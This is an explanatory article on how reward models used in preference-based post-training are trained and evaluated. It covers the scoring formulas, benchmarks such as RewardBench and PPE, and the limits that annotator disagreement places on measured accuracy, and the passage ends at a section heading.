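# How Reward Models Are Evaluated, and What Weak Benchmarks Mean for Preference-Based Post-Training

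## What a reward model does and how one can be tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score estimating how a person would judge the answer. Some versions take several answers and pick the best. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in post-training, which follows a language model's initial training on predicting text. Learning to predict text does not teach a model to follow instructions, and for most requests nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from poor ones, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers train the reward model on a limited number of these choices so that it can score any answer. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and the whole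 procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The policy learns whatever raises the reward model's score, so mistakes in the reward model pass into the policy. Developers therefore have good reason to look for these mistakes before they start training the policy.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the form of preference-based post-training that much later work builds on. The method produced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. The example used here is one of the paper's sample prompts, which asks for five ways to regain enthusiasm for one's career.

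In this project, a language model already trained on human-written example answers produces four to nine different answers to the prompt. A labeler, one of about 40 contractors, ranks them from best to worst. Four ranked answers give six pairs, and nine give 36. Each pair, together with its prompt, is called a preference pair, with the higher-ranked answer labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The ranking includes neither the labeler's reasons nor how much better one answer is than another.

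The team then trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They took the fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which converts the network's internal state into next-word probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard recipe, in which the score is the output at the answer's final token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the outputs at earlier tokens go unused. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because this saved computing power and training at the larger size could be unstable.

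The last stage uses no labelers. Across about 31,000 prompts, the policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score well. Labelers who later compared outputs on new prompts preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

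A developer can repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons of the newest policy's answers. But most of the comparisons in this project were of answers from models that preceded reinforcement learning, so the reward model learned largely from the answers of earlier models than those it later scored.

### From choices to scores

The step from rankings to numbers rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert (2025) explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is the exponential of its score r, then for answers A and B to the same prompt:

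P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing through by exp(r(A)) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Training looks for scores under which the labelers' actual choices are as probable as possible. For each preference pair, the quantity to minimize (the loss) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives one list of career ideas 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler would choose the first list. If the labeler did choose it, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the labeler chose the other list, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger change in the opposite direction.

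Adding 5 to both lists' scores raises them to 7.0 and 6.0, but the difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. Preference pairs never compare answers to different prompts, so training doesn't fix where the scale starts for any one prompt. Scores are therefore comparable only within one prompt, and a career list that scores 7.0 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 3.0. Ouyang and colleagues partly fixed the starting point by shifting all scores so that the human-written examples averaged zero, a convention that adds no information.

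### Scalar models, prompted judges and generative models

The model just described is a scalar reward model because it outputs one number. Two other types also output text. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess an answer. A generative reward model works the same way, but its developers have trained it to assess answers.

| Type | Output | Training needed | Cost of a verdict |
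|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One number | Preference pairs or ratings | One pass through the network per answer |
| Prompted judge | Usually a written assessment, then a score or a choice | None | Slow, as the model must write text each time; sometimes a provider's fee |
| Generative reward model | A written assessment, then a score or a choice | Preference pairs or known scores | About that of a prompted judge of the same size |

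Some scalar models learn from ratings on a five- or ten-point scale instead of pairs, as Wang (2025) notes in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*. Scoring can also be pointwise, which rates each answer alone, or pairwise, which compares two. Wu (2025), in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, finds that pointwise scoring is more widely used. A prompted judge can supply a training reward with a simple setup. In one experiment in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the open model Qwen3-14B received the prompt, the answer and a reference answer and returned a score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1.

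Written assessments let a developer see the basis for a score. Wang considered generative models the most robust of the three, but in mid-2025 he also thought scalar models were the only type fast enough for common use in reinforcement learning. His view on speed is now outdated, since at least two large training projects in 2026 put generative reward models inside the training loop.

### Using the score

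The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-N selection, involves no training. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Each reply therefore takes N answers' worth of computing.

Training does the computing once. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, is on-policy, meaning it learns from answers sampled from the current policy. A second network, the value model, predicts the expected score. PPO makes answers more probable if they score above this estimate and less probable if they score below it, and it limits how far a single update can move the probabilities.

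Developers usually subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model. They call it the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The quantity that training maximizes is then, on average over answers,

r(answer) − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

where β sets the price of drift. Take β = 0.05, and suppose that training has made a certain answer e^20 times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm is 20 and the charge is 1.0, enough to wipe out the lead of the 2.0 list over the 1.0 list. The ratio looks absurd (about 485 million), but over an answer of 400 tokens it comes from an average rise of 5% per token.

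The KL penalty grows without limit as the policy moves toward text to which the starting model assigns a probability near zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this keeps the policy from earning high scores with degenerate output. The penalty therefore helps guard against overoptimization, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. But Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, thought it might be wholly unnecessary. They set its coefficient at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically came to less than 0.1.

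Two methods related to PPO do not use a value model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes it as simpler and more stable than PPO. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each score with the average of the *other* answers in the group. If four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the first is 1.0 above the group average under GRPO and 1.33 above the average of the other three under RLOO. The original form of GRPO then divides the difference by the spread of the scores. Adding 5 to all four scores would leave these results unchanged, so the arbitrary starting point of the scale does not affect either method.

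DPO (direct preference optimization) leaves the separate reward model out of the training loop and trains the policy on preference pairs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how it follows from what has gone before. The policy that strikes the best balance between score and KL penalty has an exact formula: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the score gives

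r(answer) = β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula for the same reason the added 5 did. The resulting loss uses the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores, and ordinary supervised training can minimize it. Developers may still use a reward model beforehand to decide which answers go into the pairs.

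### Three ways to test a reward model

The easiest test to run uses a fixed set of prompts with answers that have already been ranked. The reward model scores the answers, and its ranking accuracy is the share of prompts for which it scores the chosen answer above every rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues reported an early example. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out and 72.4% on the groups that had supplied the training data. Labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeler's choice nearly as often as another labeler would have agreed with it.

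Ranking accuracy is popular because it is quick to measure and easy to compare. It measures only whether the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 3. The test answers also come from whatever models the benchmark's builders had available, which may write quite differently from the policy that the reward model will train.

A best-of-N test is closer to real use. A language model writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model selects one, and the tester measures the quality of the selected answers. This is one form of downstream performance, meaning the quality of the final answers when the reward model is used. The test needs a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model, such as human raters or a program that checks solutions to math problems. Experimenters often call the measure they treat as the truth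 the "gold reward", and it may itself be a second, stronger reward model.

The most informative test is to train a policy with the reward model and then evaluate the policy. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the language model already writes, whereas training can lead the policy to answers it would hardly ever have produced at the start, where the reward model may make different kinds of errors. The outcome of training is also what the developer wants to know. But training is expensive, and its outcome depends on more than the reward model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists the choice of algorithm, the training data, the quality of the value estimates and the sampling procedure among the factors that obscure the effect of a reward. A poor policy may result from a poor reward model or from a badly chosen β.

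Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran all three tests in the project they describe in *REWARDBENCH 2*, and their numbers give an idea of how much work each takes. The fixed test, their benchmark RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, nearly all with one chosen and three rejected answers, so guessing yields 25% instead of the 50% usual with pairs. For the best-of-N test, one language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing evaluations, covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following. Any number of reward models can rank the same stored answers, and the team tried 113. Each PPO run can test only one reward model, and the team tried 17. These all had to share the policy's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because mixing tokenizers complicates the software. The team averaged each trained policy's results over nine tasks, using the best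 checkpoint from a variety of training settings.

Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the best-of-16 results (0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation). They were only a rough guide to the PPO results, mainly at the low end.

### Learned rewards beside verifiable ones

Since about 2024, much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models has used verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking whether tests pass or the final answer matches. A developer does not need a reward model if every task allows such a check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this reason for training none, and adds that the noise of a learned reward could have dominated the training signal. Programs can also misjudge answers, however. Wang gives the example of a checker that rejects "180 minutes" because the answer key has "3 hours".

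Learned rewards are still used where no program can check the answer, as with advice, style or a long research report. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes both rule-based and learned rewards. Rule-based checkers handle logic, code and instruction following. For open-ended requests, a generative reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, reasoning in text before it estimates how likely the answer is to win. The system converts this estimate into a win rate using the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952, and the win rate serves as the reward. The developers subtract a penalty for length and give zero to answers with invented citations.

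An intermediate approach breaks an open-ended task into a list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a judge model that answers yes or no to each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. If two merits have weights of 5 and 3 and a fault has a weight of −2, an answer with the first merit and the fault earns (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375. Although the arithmetic is exact, the judge is a learned model and can be wrong about any criterion.

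*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave up scalar reward models altogether. It kept simple programmatic checks for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy network itself acts as a generative reward model guided by written criteria, so reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. The company says that this needs only a small set of human annotations and gives highly robust scores. It also complicates testing, because a ranking accuracy measured before the run may not hold once training has changed the judge.

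## Why testing has lagged behind training

OpenAI described InstructGPT in 2022, but RewardBench, the first benchmark built for reward models, appeared only in March 2024. In the meantime, developers of open models trained many policies on preference data without a common way to test the reward models behind them. Nathan Lambert, who maintains RewardBench, wrote later in 2024 in *RLHF roundup*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, that the benchmark had filled an "entirely empty" niche. The delay had several causes, most of which still apply.

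### Testing on familiar data

Before RewardBench, developers mostly scored open reward models on held-out parts of well-known training sets, usually Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, and Stanford Human Preferences. The reward model has never seen the held-out pairs, but they come from the same source as the training pairs. Wang argues in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* that the best way to score well was therefore to overfit to the matching training set, which does little for performance on anything else.

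*RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains some evidence for this. The open reward models UltraRM and PairRM did well on the old test sets after training on the matching training data. UltraRM did much worse on new material. One part of RewardBench includes a refusal and a harmful answer for each of 100 dangerous requests, and UltraRM preferred the refusal in only 18 cases.

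The old sets also made it hard to tell reward models apart. Labelers disagreed so often on the Anthropic and OpenAI data that accuracy tops out at 60% to 70%. RewardBench averages scores on these two sets and two other older ones. On that average, the paper's leading model, ArmoRM, scored 74.3%, the same as a weaker model built on Mistral 7B. On RewardBench's new reasoning pairs, ArmoRM scored 97.3% and the Mistral model 73.9%.

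UltraFeedback and Nectar, two large preference datasets from 2023, had no test sets, so developers who used them still tested their models on the old ones. A reward model could score well on those sets without having trained on the old data. The Starling reward models had not, and the larger one averaged 71.4%.

### One training run per reward model

To test a reward model decisively, a developer has to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the result. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 12,190 human votes to do this for nine reward models, and the cost kept them from testing more. They could not share the work between reward models because each one selected its own training pairs and so needed its own policy and votes.

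Two years later, a downstream test still requires a separate training run for each reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models with human critiques, compares four reward models by training a policy with each. The policies start from the same model and train with GRPO on the same prompts for 100 steps, and only the reward model differs.

Human judgment is the other expense. Lambert wrote in *Evaluations*, the Interconnects post that announced RewardBench, that even his employer, the nonprofit research institute AI2, could not afford human testing of every model. A language model can judge the answers for less, but one run of AlpacaEval, a popular evaluation of this kind, still cost $5 to $15 at the time, which adds up for a university group.

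A cheap judge can also make a benchmark look better than it is. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. The RMB paper reports that scores on the benchmark correlated with results on downstream evaluations such as Arena Hard, which GPT-4 also judged. Wang points out that both sides of this comparison share GPT-4's biases, including its preference for its own style. These shared biases may account for some of the agreement.

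Showing that a benchmark predicts training outcomes takes more runs than comparing two reward models, because each run adds only one data point to the correlation. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the quality of the trained policies. For nine reward models, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95.

### Why algorithms are easier to compare

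Developers of on-policy training algorithms have an easier task. They keep the reward and the data fixed, train a policy, and test its checkpoints on public language model benchmarks. If someone has published results for a rival method from the same starting model, one new run is enough for a first comparison.

In their PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues could compare any checkpoint directly with two existing models on the same nine standard tasks. Their starting model, the open Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1, and a published version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. In an earlier project that Lambert describes in the Interconnects roundup, his team replaced DPO with PPO on the same data, using a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, and gained 1.2 points.

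Developers can even follow the result during training. *R-Align* (2026) describes two runs in which the researchers tested the policy at intervals on general knowledge, science, code and instruction following. In one run, they could see the policy getting worse while its reward was still rising.

These comparisons have their own weaknesses. Lambert warned that people who claim PPO is better often don't say which evaluations they are relying on. He also said his team's PPO models were long-winded despite high AlpacaEval scores. But quick comparisons make it easy to try out ideas. By mid-2024 TRL, a popular open-source training library, offered seven loss functions for DPO alone.

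A reward-model developer can use the same public benchmarks, but only after training a policy. Developers usually want to choose among many candidate reward models before paying for any training run, so they have to use a fixed test instead.

### Fixed tests get old

The answers in a fixed test stay the same while policies improve. The human-preference part of Frick and colleagues' PPE benchmark contains answers from 20 models that were popular in 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. By October 2026, all 20 models were more than two years old. A reward model that ranks their answers correctly may do worse on answers from a current policy, whose mistakes are likely to be fewer and harder to spot. Pan and colleagues note that learned reward models also need updating as the policy improves, so an old accuracy figure may apply to neither the policy nor the reward model now in use.

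Some test answers were unrealistic from the start. Benchmark builders often produce the rejected answer by damaging a good one or by having a model answer a slightly different prompt. Frick and colleagues object that a reward model rarely has to score such errors in training. For questions with checkable solutions, they instead sampled 32 answers from the same model and let the errors arise naturally. The human-preference part of their benchmark comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, so they can replace it at any time using new votes, which most benchmarks don't have.

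A popular benchmark also becomes less useful over time. The best RewardBench score rose from 86% in March 2024 to over 95% in December. Wang estimates that about 95% of the labels are correct, so he expects further tuning to do more harm than good. By the autumn of 2024, Frick and colleagues had found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and policy quality among their nine reward models. They had picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, and in such a small and similar group the negative sign could be due to chance. Still, the benchmark did not help developers choose among the best models, which was what they most needed it for.

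### Fewer reward models to test

Outside researchers can only test the reward models that developers release. In March 2024 Lambert described reward models as "almost nonexistent in the open". Lambert and colleagues put scores for private companies' models on the RewardBench leaderboard but left them out of the paper because nobody else could reproduce the scores.

More open reward models were available by 2025, but few came from the leading laboratories. In the RewardBench 2 paper's list of top models, Google and Anthropic appear only through Gemini and Claude, which Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges. Those scores do not measure the quality of the companies' internal reward models. Nvidia is an exception because it released a 340-billion-parameter reward model, which Frick and colleagues included among their nine reward models.

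Laboratories have published little about how they test reward models internally. Lambert had heard in 2024 that most relied on agreement with human data from domains similar to the training data. That resembles the practice RewardBench was meant to replace, but it makes more sense inside a company, because a laboratory that knows which prompts its policy will train on has less need for a reward model that works in every domain.

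DPO further reduced the supply of reward models. It spread through open post-training in late 2023, and a team that runs DPO on a ready-made preference dataset never builds a separate reward model. Lambert and colleagues found more DPO-trained models than conventional reward models, so they tested both, scoring the DPO models by the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. The results were uneven. A 70-billion-parameter DPO model from the Tulu 2 family scored 76.1 overall on RewardBench but only 52.8% on the older preference sets, where guessing gives 50%.

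From 2025, developers could also avoid the problem by using verifiable rewards. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the resulting gains in mathematics and code. Verifiable rewards may have drawn effort away from testing reward models, but this is hard to prove because researchers kept publishing new benchmarks throughout.

Verifiable tasks seem to have influenced what those benchmarks test. Benchmark builders can label answers easily and reliably when a program can check them. Wang complains that JudgeBench and parts of PPE therefore test reward models on questions where a developer could use the program as the reward instead. He adds that the technical reports on Gemini 2.5, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3 still describe a role for reward models, although DeepSeek has since dropped the scalar kind.

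Some of the lag may come from how researchers divide their work. Specialists in evaluation metrics also build models that score generated text, for example on factual accuracy. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) finds that less than 10% of the two fields' citations go from one field to the other. In two small experiments, reward-modeling methods did worse than dedicated metrics on specialized tasks, so reward-model researchers may be solving problems that metrics specialists have already worked on.

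### Too few benchmarks, or too little validation?

Researchers disagree about which part of testing has lagged. For Frick and colleagues, it was establishing a link between benchmark scores and training results. In October 2024 they counted RewardBench as the only earlier benchmark for reward models, and nobody had shown that its scores predicted the quality of a policy trained with the reward model.

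In 2025, Malik and colleagues argued instead that evaluation had advanced while the usefulness of reward models in training had not kept up, since simpler methods such as DPO reportedly worked better in many cases. Their PPO experiments lend this some support. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to that of the published DPO model, as long as the reward model and its training data suited the policy.

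That result can also count against the benchmark. If a gap of almost 19 points makes no difference to the policy, the score may be measuring something that doesn't matter for training. Or PPO may already have improved the policy as much as that starting model and data allowed, in which case no benchmark could have separated the reward models by their effect on the policy. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Malik and colleagues also call the evaluation of reward models "still nascent", so their position is closer to Frick and colleagues' than it first appears.

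Later work mostly supports the emphasis on the missing link. In the two runs from *R-Align*, the reward models had similar scores on three common benchmarks, yet one policy kept improving and the other collapsed. A single pair of reward models shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes and reports a similar problem. RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not reliably lead to a better ArenaHard result after training. A better metric may only partly solve the problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking mistakes by the harm they do in training, which usually improves the metric's correlation with policy quality, but the correlation can still be weak.

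There are many benchmarks for reward models. In mid-2025, Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 with seven earlier text-only benchmarks, and Wang already thought it "virtually impossible" to cover every evaluation. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) names at least 30, including tests for long answers, retrieved documents and personal preferences. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on training generative reward models, uses eight public test suites and 35,184 test items.

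Despite that large total, the *RM-OPD* evaluation covers only mathematics, code and safety, the fields the paper's models are trained in, and uses just 633 of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts. A large number of test items is weak evidence of how well a reward model handles open-ended requests, for which developers most need a learned reward.

Far fewer benchmarks have evidence from actual training. Malik and colleagues cite the earlier benchmarks RMB, which was compared with best-of-N results, and PPE, which was compared with trained policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) observes that most benchmarks still test reward models in isolation, and reports that its own scores match both best-of-N and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks' scores do.

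In each of these cases, the people who built the benchmark also validated it. Independent checks would be more convincing. The closest thing to one comes from Malik and colleagues, who compared other benchmarks with their own downstream results, and the findings are discouraging. As with RewardBench 2, scores on those benchmarks correlated well with best-of-N performance but only weakly with the outcome of reinforcement learning.

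## Human preferences as the yardstick

For open-ended requests, the labels in a ranking test must come from people or a language model used in their place. The meaning of a score then depends on who the people were, whether they could mark a tie, and how many judged each pair.

### Who votes, and on what

The labels in PPE's human-preference set come from votes on Chatbot Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a visitor to the site types any prompt, compares two models' answers, and votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters get no grading guidelines. The operators ask only for a comparison because they doubted they could hold so many people to one standard.

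Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons, weighted so that 20 models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 of the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, fewer than three votes each on average. The prompts cover over 121 languages, although 8,842 prompts are in English. The team favored models already trained with RLHF because it expected those models' answers to be harder for a reward model to judge.

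One visitor votes on each comparison. The team relies on the size of the set to even out individual quirks, which works for averages but leaves no second vote to check any single label against.

PPE leaves ties out of its accuracy figure. The remaining pairs are probably easier, since the voter saw a difference. Excluding ties also means that a reward model isn't penalized for giving very different scores to two equally good answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports agreement both with and without ties. The two figures aren't comparable, because random votes would agree a third of the time when a tie is an option and half the time when it isn't.

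The "both are bad" button has a different problem, which is that voters' standards rise over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the period, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. But in 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Votes on which answer is better therefore keep their meaning longer than votes on whether an answer is good enough, which is a point in favor of pairwise tests.

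### Accuracy, rankings and confidence

PPE compares a reward model with the voters in several ways. One is ranking accuracy, the share of untied comparisons in which the model scores the voter's pick above the other answer.

The reward model's choices also give each of the 20 language models a win rate, which can be used to rank them. Frick and colleagues compare this ranking with the voters' ranking using the Spearman and Kendall correlations, which are 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They also compare the head-to-head win rates between language models based on the reward model's choices with those based on the voters' choices.

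Among the confidence metrics, separability is the share of the 190 possible pairs of language models that the reward model separates by more than the margin of error. Confidence agreement measures whether its rankings of those pairs match the voters'. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better and confident mistakes raise it the most.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Spearman | Separability | Brier score | Accuracy when the shorter answer won |
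|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of prompted judges | 68.6% | 0.97 | 84% | 0.05 | 55.3% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 85% | 0.07 | 55.8% |
| Length-only baseline | 59.8% | 0.34 | 76% | 0.33 | 6.1% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 79% | 0.14 | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 69% | 0.07 | 54.5% |

Athene-RM-70B was the most accurate of the dedicated reward models. Five others did worse than the baseline, which favors the longer answer. The Skywork model had the lowest accuracy of all, yet it ranked the 20 language models almost as well as the judge ensemble did. Each language model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so a reward model's mistakes can cancel out if they don't favor particular language models. The baseline's mistakes don't cancel, because some language models consistently write longer answers than others.

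LMArena's announcement of the benchmark, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, suggests using accuracy when the task is to rank individual answers, as in training, and Spearman correlation when the task is to rank models.

### Why a perfect reward model would not score 100%

The best accuracy in the table is below 70%, but some of the votes are themselves mistakes. Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, and that a vote picks it with probability q. A reward model with true accuracy a matches the vote when both are right or both are wrong:

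measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

At q = 0.75, a perfect reward model scores 75% and one that guesses still scores 50%. A true accuracy of 90% is measured as 70%, and 80% as 65%, so a 10-point gap shrinks to 5 points. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2q − 1.

Solving the formula for *a* converts a measured score into a true accuracy. The result depends heavily on *q*, which can't be estimated from a test set with one vote per comparison. The table below applies four possible values of *q* to the PPE scores.

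| If votes are right | Perfect model scores | Judge ensemble's true accuracy | Athene-RM-70B's true accuracy | Length baseline's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 96% | 91% | 75% |
| 75% of the time | 75% | 87% | 83% | 70% |
| 80% of the time | 80% | 81% | 78% | 66% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 73% | 71% | 62% |

On these assumptions, the judge ensemble could be nearly perfect or wrong more than a quarter of the time.

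The formula also assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of the voters' errors, which is unlikely. Suppose that half the pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so close that both the voters and the reward model are guessing. Each is right 75% of the time overall, so the formula predicts a score of 62.5%. The actual score is 75%, the average of 100% on the obvious half and 50% on the close half. A perfect reward model would be indistinguishable from this one on the test. It would also score 75%, because its correct choices on the close pairs would match the voters' guesses only half the time.

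Shared biases distort the score further. When voters pick a longer but worse answer and the reward model also scores it higher, the mistake counts as a success, so a reward model can score above q.

### How often people agree

Researchers can estimate q by having several people judge the same pair. Two independent judges who are each right with probability q will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies a q of about 0.84. The ceiling is therefore about 84%, higher than the agreement rate, as long as one answer really is better.

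Chiang and colleagues had experts judge some Arena comparisons again. The experts agreed with the original voters in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. They agreed with each other in 79.4% of one set of comparisons and 89.8% of another, so even careful judges disagree fairly often.

People may also agree with each other less as the answers improve. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports this pattern for synthetic speech. Individual listeners agreed with a clear majority 88.7% of the time on recordings with many audible flaws, but only 76.4% of the time on cleaner commercial systems. If text behaves the same way, the ceiling on a preference test will fall as its builders add newer models.

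More votes per pair reduce random error. If each annotator is right 75% of the time, the majority of three independent annotators is right 84% of the time, and the majority of five 90%. Nvidia had several annotators judge each pair in its open dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The dataset contains 40,476 samples, each a prompt with two answers, covering general requests, science and technology, code, and 13 languages other than English. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions took part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed work experience in software engineering.

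For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five annotators independently judged which answer in each sample was better and by how much, from "slightly better" to "much better". They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. Nvidia kept the three judgments closest to one another and dropped the sample if even those differed by more than two points. It measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones and is 1 for full agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The dataset's kappa was 0.890.

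That figure describes the data after filtering. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect of each filtering step on the previous dataset. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept the three closest judgments for each task and dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement, and to 0.878 after they dropped another 22% whose average judgment showed no preference. Together, these steps removed about 30% of the tasks.

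Part of the increase is automatic. Even if five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree. Dropping disputed pairs makes sense for training data, where an unreliable label may do harm. Dropping them from a test would raise its ceiling, but the test would then show little about how a reward model handles pairs that people disagree on.

The forced choice has better support. Annotators had also rated each answer separately, and when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A tie button might have hidden some of these small but real differences.

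### When people want different things

The arithmetic so far assumes that each pair has a better answer, but sometimes people want different things. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a long one, more votes will only measure that split more precisely. A reward model that knows nothing about the users still can't predict individual votes with more than 60% accuracy.

With several votes per pair, researchers can calculate this kind of ceiling without deciding which answer is truly better. A model does best by picking the majority's choice, which matches a randomly chosen vote 80% of the time when a pair's votes split four to one. *TASTE* (2026) reports an average ceiling of 74.1% for its dataset of graphic designs, which has five raters per pair, and treats any accuracy above 78% as a sign of leaked test data or faulty labels.

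Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of annotator disagreement in two datasets with open-ended requests, mostly from real users. They set aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Annotators still disagreed about the better answer on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 data included samples that Nvidia had filtered out of its release. The raw kappas were low, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

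The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

These shares are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). But differences in what people wanted were clearly more common than factual errors that some annotators missed or took less seriously.

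Standard reward models represent such splits poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's ratings on a five-point scale. When annotators agreed on the better answer, the predicted ratings differed by 1.57 points on average. When annotators were split, with strong preferences on both sides, the difference was still 1.34, compared with 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. A policy trained with such a reward learns to favor one group's preference almost as strongly as if everyone agreed. Their alternative model predicts a range of scores for each answer and was better at identifying disputed pairs.

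Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so it does not reward this improvement.

### Style control

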